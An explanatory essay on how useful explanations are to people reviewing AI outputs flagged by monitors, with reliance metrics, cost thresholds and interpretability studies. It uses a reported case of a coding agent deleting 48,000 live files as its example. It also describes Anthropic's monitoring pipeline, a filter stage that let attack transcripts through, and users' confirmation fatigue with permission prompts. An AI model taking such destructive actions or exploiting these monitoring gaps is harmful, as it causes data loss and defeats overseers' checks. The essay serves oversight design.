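# How useful explanations are to people who review flagged AI outputs

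## What a reviewer of a flagged output has to decide

AI systems now produce far more text, code and computer actions than people can read. Companies that run them therefore use a second automated system, a monitor, to check the outputs and flag any that may be wrong, harmful or against the rules. Users and staff can flag outputs too. A person, the reviewer, then decides what happens to each flagged output. Reviewers often have a few minutes per item, and their screen usually shows an explanation, which here means anything that accounts for the model's output or the monitor's flag.

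Designers add explanations to help people make better decisions, but researchers have often judged explanations by other standards, such as how faithfully they reflect a model's workings or how well users say they understand them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves a specified decision. On this view, experiments with people are needed to find out whether the type of model matters much compared with the reviewer's knowledge, the time allowed and the stakes. Those experiments can't give a clear answer until someone specifies the options the reviewer is choosing between.

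### From the monitor to the reviewer

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, an Anthropic model that carries out coding tasks by running commands on a computer, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and the figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* are based only on the developer's account. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, and most of the work went well. But when it rebuilt a testing environment, it treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions, so badly that the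 developer could not recover the file history.

Suppose a monitor had been reading this agent's transcript, the running record of its instructions, reasoning, commands and results, and had flagged a delete command that reached far beyond the test folder, among hundreds of lines of routine work. A reviewer might still never have seen it. Anthropic described its own monitoring in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Monitors built on another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read most of what agents do for the company's staff. A second stage then filters out common false alarms, removing 95 per cent of one monitor's flags, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying of the rest for a researcher to read. When staff slipped five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage let four through.

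The same report describes two incidents similar to the developer's, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the later stages did not pass either one to a reviewer, so even a good explanation could not have helped. Anthropic would have liked to see both cases, and thinks they were not passed on probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk pathways.

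If the file deletion does get through, the reviewer has roughly five courses open.

| Decision | In the case of the deleted files | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Close the item and let the agent carry on | Whether the developer wanted those files gone |
| Ask for more | Call up the full transcript or a folder listing, or put a question to the developer | Whether the answer could still change the decision |
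| Escalate | Pass the item to someone with more knowledge or authority | Whether the case is beyond the reviewer's competence or powers |
| Block | Stop the command, or stop the agent | How likely harm is, and what a needless stop would cost |
| Repair the system | Restore the files, look for similar cases, change the tools, the monitor or the model's training | What caused the deletion |

A reviewer can combine these options, for example by blocking the agent at once and asking for more information afterwards. Escalating a case leads to further decisions. At Anthropic, people who find strange behaviour report it on an internal messaging channel, and staff then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. The company may then undo the damage, quickly patch its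 security or the monitor, or change how it trains its models.

An action can be blocked only if a monitor checks it before it runs. When a monitor reads transcripts afterwards, any deleted files are already gone, and only the agent's further work can be stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, that checks each command for destructive actions such as mass deletion before the command runs. In the summer of 2026 the company added another classifier for its test environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks an attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a human. The reviewer of such an alert has to decide whether the block should stand. Organisations can also settle some cases before any reviewer sees them. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes rules that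 refuse a given kind of command outright and rules that always leave the decision to the user.

### Explaining the output and explaining the flag

An explanation of the flagged deletion may concern either the agent's output or the monitor's flag. The agent deleted the files because it mistook junctions for folders. The monitor flagged the deletion because the command removed files outside the folder in the agent's instructions. When a screen has a single box marked "reason" beside an item, a reviewer can easily mistake one explanation for the other.

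Explaining the flag and explaining the agent's behavior help with different decisions. To choose between dismissing and blocking, the reviewer needs to know whether harm is real or likely, and the explanation of the flag at least shows where to look. But if the developer had asked the agent to clear out the live folder, that explanation could correctly describe why the monitor raised the flag even though the flag was a false alarm. The cause of the deletion hardly affects whether to stop the agent, since 48,000 files are missing either way, but it matters a lot for the repair. If the agent misread a junction, the remedy is safer file-handling tools, whereas if it read an instruction to leave the live files alone and deleted them anyway, the remedy is an investigation and perhaps a change in training.

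Explanations of either sort come in four common kinds. One is a rationale, which is an explanation that a model writes in sentences. For the deletion, a model might write, "The agent deleted files recursively through a link that leads out of the test folder." The reviewer can understand that within seconds. But a rationale is also a model output and can be wrong about the events or about the model's reasons. Anthropic's staff read some of the reasoning traces their monitors produce and judged them reasonably faithful, but the company's report gives no figures to support this.

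Feature attribution marks which parts of the input most influenced a model's result. On a transcript, it would look like highlighting, darkest on the delete command. LIME, a widely used method, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to how the result changes. SHAP, another, divides the result among the parts of the input by their average contribution. Both describe the model's behaviour, and the reviewer still has to work out what that implies about the files.

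Similar examples are earlier cases that resemble the one under review. Guo and colleagues distinguish the nearest case with the same predicted label from the nearest case with a different label, which they call a counterfactual example. A reviewer of a flagged mass deletion might compare it with one past transcript in which a mass deletion destroyed a week's work and another in which it was an ordinary clean-up.

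The fourth kind, the evidence pointer, is a link or highlight that takes the reviewer to the source material needed to check a claim. Here it could lead to the log line that shows the path is in the live folder, or to a listing of that folder before and after. Not everyone would call this an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports an experiment on how far people rely on AI advice, treats evidence and explanations as separate things to show them. This distinction matters in practice because a reviewer can follow a pointer without relying on either system's account of what happened.

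Guo and colleagues calculated how much an explanation by itself could help with a medical decision, using hospital records and chest radiographs. An ideal decision-maker who extracted everything from the patient's data would score about a quarter higher than one who knew only how common the disease was. With only the explanation, the gain would be far smaller. Similar examples carried more information than LIME or SHAP, but all of them carried much less than the underlying data. These calculations assume a perfect reasoner, and Guo and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold for people. The results are still a reason to keep the transcript available to whoever reads the explanation.

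### Interpretable to a person, for a task

The developer, the reviewer and an auditor who looks into the incident a month later would each want something different from an explanation of the same deletion. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, build that fact into their definitions. An explanation is the information a system provides about the cause of its output; an interpretation is the understanding that someone gains from it. A system is interpretable to the extent that a particular person gains that information and can make use of it. Interpretability in this sense belongs to a pairing of system and person, with a task in view, and nobody can read it off the model alone. (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had drawn a related conclusion for research in 2017, when they graded ways of testing interpretability by how close they come to real users doing real work.)

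Tomsett and colleagues sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by the decisions, data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles. A driver with a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject. A bank clerk who enters a loan application, by contrast, may only pass on a decision whose logic senior staff have fixed.

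The scheme covers one machine learning system at a time, though Tomsett and colleagues note that such settings often overlap in practice. Flag review is one such overlap, since it involves both an agent and a monitor. The developer is an operator and executor with respect to the agent, but a decision-subject with respect to the monitor, because the developer's work stops if the reviewer upholds the flag. The reviewer is an executor with respect to the monitor and something close to an examiner with respect to the agent.

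According to Tomsett and colleagues, executors need explanations of outputs but gain little from what they call transparency (information about a system's internals and training data) unless they also operate the system. Examiners need both, as well as records that let an investigator later see exactly the explanation the system gave at the time. A reviewer who only has to uphold or lift a block can therefore manage with the monitor's reason and the relevant part of the transcript. A reviewer who must also find out why the agent went wrong needs its instructions, its logs and perhaps help from the people who built it.

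Interests can also conflict. A lender may worry that an applicant who understands the scoring system too well will game it. Similarly, a detailed explanation of every flag would show the agent's users which wordings get past the monitor, so the reviewer and the developer may need different explanations.

Tomsett and colleagues drew the six roles from discussions of example scenarios and present them as a first draft. They did not test whether people in different roles make better decisions when given different explanations. A role also doesn't determine what a reviewer knows. Two reviewers with the same job title may differ in whether they understand the word "junction".

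### Two ways of being wrong

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction in automation research to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two failures misuse and disuse. Overreliance is usually unintentional, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer can distrust a monitor on principle and still accept its verdicts without checking them at the end of a long shift. The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), following earlier work, describes as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

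Most experiments give people a single AI adviser, but a reviewer of a flagged output has to weigh the agent's output against the monitor's flag. A reviewer who blocks a harmless deletion has relied too much on the monitor and too little on the agent, and one who allows a harmful deletion has done the reverse. "Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which system they refer to. The natural choice is the agent, since the purpose of the review is to catch its errors.

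With that settled, two numbers describe how well a reviewer does:

- q0, the correction rate, is the share of items the reviewer gets right among those on which the AI is wrong. In flag review it is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer stops.
- q1 is the share of items the reviewer gets right among those on which the AI is right. In flag review it is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer lets through.

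When the reviewer has only two options, the rate of overreliance is 1 − q0 and the rate of underreliance is 1 − q1. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the items, the reviewer's overall accuracy is *a* × q1 + (1 − *a*) × q0. Accuracy can therefore rise even when overreliance gets worse. For example, a queue might hold 100 flagged outputs, of which 20 are harmful and 80 are false alarms. Without explanations, a reviewer stops 14 of the 20 and lets through 60 of the 80, so q0 is 0.70, q1 is 0.75 and accuracy is 74 per cent. With explanations, the reviewer stops 10 and lets through 72. Accuracy rises to 82 per cent, but the reviewer lets through four more harmful outputs.

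Approval rates are even less informative. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each command, which makes the user a kind of reviewer. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 93 per cent of the commands were harmless. But in a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged this kind of review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request, probably because users so rarely see a malicious command that they stop being careful. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the company's permission system, calls this problem confirmation fatigue. This evidence suggests that q0 is low, but measuring it would require a set of commands already known to be harmful.

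Some researchers record what people thought before they saw the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures that depend on this. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer after receiving wrong advice. Relative AI-reliance is how often people who start out wrong change their answer after receiving correct advice. Unlike q0 and q1, these measures separate the effect of the advice from what people could do without it. But they require a first judgement made without the advice, and a reviewer who opens an item from a queue of flags has normally seen the monitor's verdict before forming a view.

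### The action threshold

Neither accuracy accounts for how bad each mistake is, and in flag review the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally bad. Suppose a monitor has stopped the agent at the delete command, and the reviewer must either uphold the block or lift it. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the command would do harm. Let C_false be the loss from blocking a harmless command and C_miss the loss from letting a harmful one run, and assume correct decisions carry no loss.

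Blocking goes wrong only if the command is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Lifting the block goes wrong only if the command is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

and solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a wrongful block wastes 5 hours of work and a missed harm loses 50. The reviewer should then block a command if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 5/55, or about 9 per cent, even if it is most likely harmless. Guo and colleagues use a medical example with the same structure, in which a doctor should do a biopsy once the probability of disease passes a level set by how harmful a needless biopsy would be.

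An explanation can be useful or do damage only if it changes the reviewer's decision, which means moving the estimated chance of harm across the threshold. A reviewer who puts that chance at 30 per cent will block the output. An explanation that raises the estimate to 60 per cent may leave the reviewer feeling much better informed, but the decision and its result stay the same. An explanation that lowers the estimate from 30 to 5 per cent leads the reviewer to lift the block. If 5 per cent is the right figure, the expected loss falls from 4.75 to 2.5. If the explanation was persuasive but wrong, and the true figure was still 30 per cent, the expected loss rises from 3.5 to 15.

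Costs of this kind also reverse the verdict on the queue of 100. Without explanations, the reviewer missed 6 harmful outputs and blocked 20 harmless ones, for a total cost of 400. With explanations, the reviewer missed 10 harmful outputs and blocked only 8 harmless ones, for a total cost of 540. The explanations improved accuracy by eight percentage points but raised the total cost by about a third.

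The threshold depends partly on circumstances unrelated to the model or the explanation. Many of the developers who commented on the deleted project criticised the lack of remote backups. With a good backup, a missed harm might have meant a loss of 10 instead of 50, and the threshold would have been 33 per cent. The explanation that raised the reviewer's estimate from 30 to 60 per cent, worthless before, would then have changed the decision. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a much larger loss, with months of work gone and a finished season that could not air. A loss on that scale brings the threshold close to zero, and only an explanation that nearly rules out harm can justify letting the command run.

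The same arithmetic applies to asking for more information. At 30 per cent, the reviewer's best choice is to block, with an expected loss of 3.5, so an inquiry that settled the question for certain would be worth up to 3.5. At 60 per cent, it would be worth only up to 2. Its value peaks at about 4.5, at the threshold between blocking and allowing. If the inquiry takes reviewer and developer time worth 3, it is worthwhile at 30 per cent but not at 60. The explanation that could not change a choice between blocking and allowing can therefore still prevent a needless inquiry, and anyone judging explanations has to count all the decisions open to the reviewer.

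Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value to a perfect reasoner who already has the model's input and answer, because a program computes the explanation from those two things. Any benefit to a real reviewer must therefore come from that reviewer's limits, such as not knowing what a junction is or not having time to read the whole transcript. The proof assumes that the reviewer has everything the model had, so it doesn't apply to someone who sees only a summary. Even a perfect reasoner could learn from an evidence pointer that leads outside the transcript, for instance to the backup server's list of files.

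## Whether a simpler model makes errors easier to catch

If explanations help only because reviewers are short of knowledge and time, one remedy is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for doing this wherever a decision deeply affects people's lives. In her terms, an inherently interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that lets a person follow how it reaches a result. A black box is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner, so a second program has to produce a post-hoc explanation of what it did. If Rudin is right that faults are easier to find in interpretable models, the type of model should matter a great deal to reviewers.

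### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to what the model computes. If it were, it would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

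An explanation can predict the model's results well and still get its reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS partly from race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula that includes race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used it. Other explanations leave out too much to be informative. Rudin shows two highlighted versions of one dog photograph that look essentially the same, although one explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other explains "transverse flute".

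Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something meaningful. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the answers on a 130-question form, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

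Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expert labour and computation to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. The claim about accuracy is also weaker for images and text than for tables. Nobody has a three-rule model that can replace an agent that writes and runs code. Simplifying the monitor is more promising, because plain rules can produce some of its flags. For example, a rule could flag any delete command that reaches outside the task folder. The rule would then be a complete and accurate explanation of the flag.

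### What people did with a transparent model

Rudin uses cases from practice to support the claim about finding faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that claim in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

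The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features of the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference between the groups came almost entirely from how the model looked.

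After ten practice rounds, each participant with a model went through twelve new apartments, first guessing what the model would predict, then seeing its prediction, and finally giving an estimate of their own. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The 2021 conference version of the paper gives these average results for them:

| Model on the screen | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
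|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shown, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Weights shown, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Weights hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Weights hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The transparent two-feature model's predictions were by far the easiest to anticipate, but participants followed them no more closely than those of the opaque eight-feature model, and their own estimates were no better. Any model improved the estimates by roughly $100,000, while the differences between models were at most $16,000, on an average price of $1.2 million. Participants would have done even better if they had copied the model's predictions.

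The experiment used its last two apartments to test whether people noticed large mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment and an invented apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. People who saw the weights were also less accurate on the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real sale price, and people with no model were the most accurate. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had similar results.

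Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause was information overload, by which they mean an overload of visual attention rather than memory. A screen full of weights draws attention away from the apartment, so people overlook its odd layout. Anchoring could also have played a part. Participants had just written down a guess at the model's prediction, and those who understood the model well would have written a number that was already too high.

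In the third experiment, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned there was a model, and then revised their estimates. The harm from transparency disappeared. Either account could explain this, because these participants had already studied each apartment and had their own earlier price in front of them. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, and it warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people valued the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $1.43 million if they could see the weights and $1.32 million if they could not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

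The harm persisted when nobody made a guess, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole cause. The warning's effect fits the overload account, but a warning might also make people doubt the model. The researchers did not record where participants looked or what they were thinking, so they could not separate these possibilities.

The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, and experts might do better. Even so, the result counts against the view that the type of model determines how easily people catch its errors. The weights on the screen were a completely faithful explanation, yet the people who saw them corrected the model less in the cases where it most needed correcting. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and working out where the model would go wrong. An engineer can do the same when examining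 a monitor before it goes into use, but a reviewer handling a single flag doesn't have time, and it usually isn't part of their job.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Rule lists like the one Rudin offers in place of COMPAS can also be hard to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured what makes them hard. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, like those machine learning systems produce. The rules described which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

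Participants predicted the system's recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The second task is close to what a reviewer does with a rule-based flag. The third resembles asking whether the monitor would still have flagged a delete command if the files had been in the test folder.

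New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds, and together they could add around 20. Making the rules longer added about ten seconds, and repeating the same condition in several rules made no reliable difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a recurring condition was spelled out inside each rule than when it was given a name and defined once, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. On this evidence, a reviewer would work faster with "deletes files outside the task folder" than with "out-of-scope destructive action" and a definition elsewhere on the screen.

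No kind of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. Only the type of question did, with people making more mistakes when they had to work out the effect of a changed fact than when they predicted a recommendation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier report of the work, also found strong effects on time and little effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. When they imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply, and they expect that explanations that take longer to use would lead to more errors under a deadline. Their tasks also test only whether people can apply the rules, not whether they can tell when a recommendation that follows the rules is bad for the alien. Reviewers face a similar problem when a flag follows a monitor's rule but is a false alarm.

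### Faults that nobody thought to look for

A model can perform well in tests by relying on a spurious cue, which occurs alongside the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray equipment, not the patient. Rudin thinks an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether post-hoc explanations reveal spurious cues.

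The researchers planted the cues themselves, so they knew which models were faulty. In one dataset of hand X-rays, used to estimate children's bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image in the pre-puberty category. In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test each model, they added the cue to images from other categories. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85 per cent of those images into the cue's category, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

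Feature attributions highlighted the tag when the researchers showed a faulty model an image that contained it. They didn't reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. On ordinary images without a tag, the attributions gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model. They also tended to highlight the tag when a normal model didn't use it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a model was using it. A monitor's highlights could mislead a reviewer in the same way. If the word "production" is highlighted in a file path, the reviewer can't safely conclude that the word caused the flag.

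Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three explanations: a feature attribution, a ranking of the most influential training images, or a concept score, which measures how much the model depends on an idea the user has named in advance. The researchers told half the participants about possible spurious cues.

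Among people who didn't know about the cues, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the cues and saw the concept scores. When people saw the ranking of training images, the median was 3 for both normal and faulty models, so the ranking didn't help them tell the two apart.

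*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and its subtitle says that some of them may be effective. Even if an explanation contains information about the cue, a person still has to recognise it. In the study with 200 people, whether participants doubted a faulty model or rejected it depended on what they had been told, and only with one kind of explanation. Reviewers who see one flagged item at a time have a further difficulty, because the item may not contain the cue.

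### Reading a language model's internals

Newer tools look inside a language model instead of relating its inputs to its outputs. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers start from the premise that a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the list in a form that should be easier to read. One half turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *h*, and the other half tries to rebuild the original from *h*, producing an approximation *x̂*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

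‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *h*, so most of them stay at zero for any given text, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call each entry in *h* a feature. Nobody chose or named the feature, as someone would an apartment's floor area, so another language model reads passages that activate it and writes a short description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". To check the description, a model uses it to predict how strongly the feature responds to other passages, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

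In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a detector of AI-written text for people such as teachers and peer-review organisers. They discarded every feature whose description scored below 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking, and trained a simple weighted sum on the rest. For each flagged text, the detector can list the features that contributed most, each with a description of at most 20 words.

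The results partly support Rudin's view of accuracy. Dugan and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On texts like those in the training data, an opaque detector scored 98 and the best readable one of comparable design scored 97. A readable version built on a general-purpose language model scored 91 on those texts, but on an unfamiliar test set it scored 92 while the opaque detector scored 75. None of these is as simple as three rules, because a network with about two billion parameters still computes the features. The list shows exactly how the final sum came out, but the descriptions only approximate what each feature responds to.

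A language model wrote each of those descriptions from ten documents and scored it on 50 more, with no person involved in the scoring. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies and describe what would count as strong evidence for a feature's description, including tests of whether it can distinguish true examples from counterexamples and near-misses. Passing such tests would show that a description is accurate, but not that it improves a reviewer's decisions. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that automated scores can mislead, because in several settings researchers got similar overall scores from trained language models and from models with randomised weights.

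A teacher who receives a flagged essay with a list of this kind would first need a pointer to the sentence responsible for each feature's value, because the detector records only the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the essay. The teacher would also need to know how often honest students write that way, and preferably to see earlier essays by the same student. A feature's absence from the list proves little. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that a feature may fail to respond to some examples of its own concept because a more specialised feature responds to them instead.

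Specialists have trouble with such evidence too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how one network worked. A third study later found both partly right. Data scientists have also over-trusted and misused simpler tools such as SHAP. A teacher with ten minutes can't determine what a feature represents, but can read the sentence it points to and compare it with the student's other work.

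### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that requiring deployers to prove no such model exists would keep almost all black boxes out of high-stakes decisions. A milder proposal would make organisations report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. The main reason for such rules is that people should be able to find out what a model actually computed, and the experiments on reviewers don't undermine that reason. An auditor can test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model, regardless of who will read the explanation.

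How useful an explanation is also depends on who reads it and what they have to decide. The apartment model's weights were a perfectly faithful explanation, but seeing them made its worst mistakes harder to notice. The warning about bedrooms and bathrooms helped people correct those mistakes without explaining how the model worked. A similar one-line warning might be enough for a reviewer deciding whether to stop the agent that deleted the files, but not for the engineer who has to prevent another deletion.

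## Matching the explanation to what the reviewer knows

A one-line warning that a command reaches outside the test folder only helps a reviewer who can check whether it does and judge whether that matters. It is hard to tell from a job title who can do this. In the six-role scheme of Tomsett and colleagues, a doctor and a patient who make decisions using a medical model's output are both executors, yet they need very different explanations. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. They don't think a scale from novice to expert is any better, because it treats expertise as one quantity and leaves out what people learn from practice and from their own lives.

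### Three kinds of knowledge and one flag

Suresh and colleagues replace roles and scales with a grid. One side lists three contexts in which knowledge can matter: machine learning, the subject of the model's data, and what they call the milieu. The milieu includes the physical surroundings, such as a bank or a courthouse, and the wider society. For someone reviewing flags, the most important part of the milieu is the workplace.

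The other side of the grid lists three forms of knowledge. Formal knowledge is the theory in textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn by demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge consists of memories, values and a feel for the work, and it is hard to write down.

In the file deletion example, suppose the reviewer sees the one-sentence rationale about a link that leads out of the test folder. A reviewer who knows Windows file systems can check it by listing the folder and seeing where the junction points. This takes instrumental as well as formal knowledge, because someone may be able to define a junction without ever having used the command that shows its target.

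The same reviewer may not know whether anyone wanted those files. A colleague of the developer might never have heard of junctions but know that the live folder held the only copy of the project, or that the developer had asked for a clean-up that morning. Reviewers need this kind of workplace knowledge both to estimate how likely harm is and to judge how bad it would be, which sets the threshold the estimate must reach before they act.

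A reviewer with a background in machine learning knows that the rationale was written by a model and may not describe what led the agent to issue the command. That reviewer could replace the junction with an ordinary folder and rerun the agent in a safe copy to see what it does. The result would help with the repair, but hardly at all with the decision to stop the agent.

Suresh and colleagues developed the grid from research on expertise, teaching and law, and showed it could describe the users in 58 papers on interpretability. They did not test whether fitting explanations to a person's place in the grid leads to better decisions. The evidence on that comes from experiments comparing people who differ in one kind of knowledge.

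### Physicians with and without training in the task

The best evidence is about subject knowledge, and much of it comes from medicine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

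The radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising bad advice. They rated wrong advice well below right advice, while the other physicians marked it down much less. But recognising poor advice did not reliably stop either group from following it. Radiologists performed 40 per cent better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians 38 per cent. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from an AI, but followed it just as often as advice labelled as coming from a human.

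Among radiologists, 28 per cent misjudged both of the cases that came with wrong advice, and 28 per cent got both right. Among the other physicians, the shares were 42 and 17 per cent. These figures imply that radiologists corrected the wrong advice about 50 per cent of the time and the others about 38 per cent. Training therefore helped, but radiologists still missed half of the errors. Some of those misses would have happened without the advice, because some X-rays are hard to read, but the experiment had no group that worked alone, so we can't tell how many.

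Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both cases with wrong advice wrong "susceptible", and found no measured trait that predicted who these physicians would be. Chance may be the reason. If every radiologist had an even chance of correcting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both, which is close to what happened. Two cases per person are too few to show that a particular reviewer is easily led. The scores on all eight cases are a better sign of how much ability varies. Among radiologists, 13 per cent made no mistakes and 3 per cent got half or fewer right, compared with 4 per cent and 28 per cent of the other physicians.

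Wrong advice did particular damage in two cases where the disease was in a place that readers of X-rays often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. In other cases, physicians could have found the right answer by changing the contrast or magnifying the image. People in these cases did not know where to look or which tool to use, and a short pointer could fill that gap without explaining how the adviser reached its conclusion.

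In a later experiment, the researchers gave something like that pointer to 222 physicians from the same two groups (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). Some X-rays had a mark showing where the suggested condition was visible, while others came with only the written advice. The marks improved the internal and emergency physicians' diagnoses by 5.7 per cent, and with the marks these physicians did about as well as the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4 per cent, too little to rule out chance.

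The two gains are only about two percentage points apart, and the researchers tested each group separately instead of testing whether the gains differed. These results therefore don't establish that explanations help people with less training more. The marks also seem to have helped radiologists considerably on the hardest X-ray. A reviewer's general level of training may matter less than whether they already know what a particular item requires.

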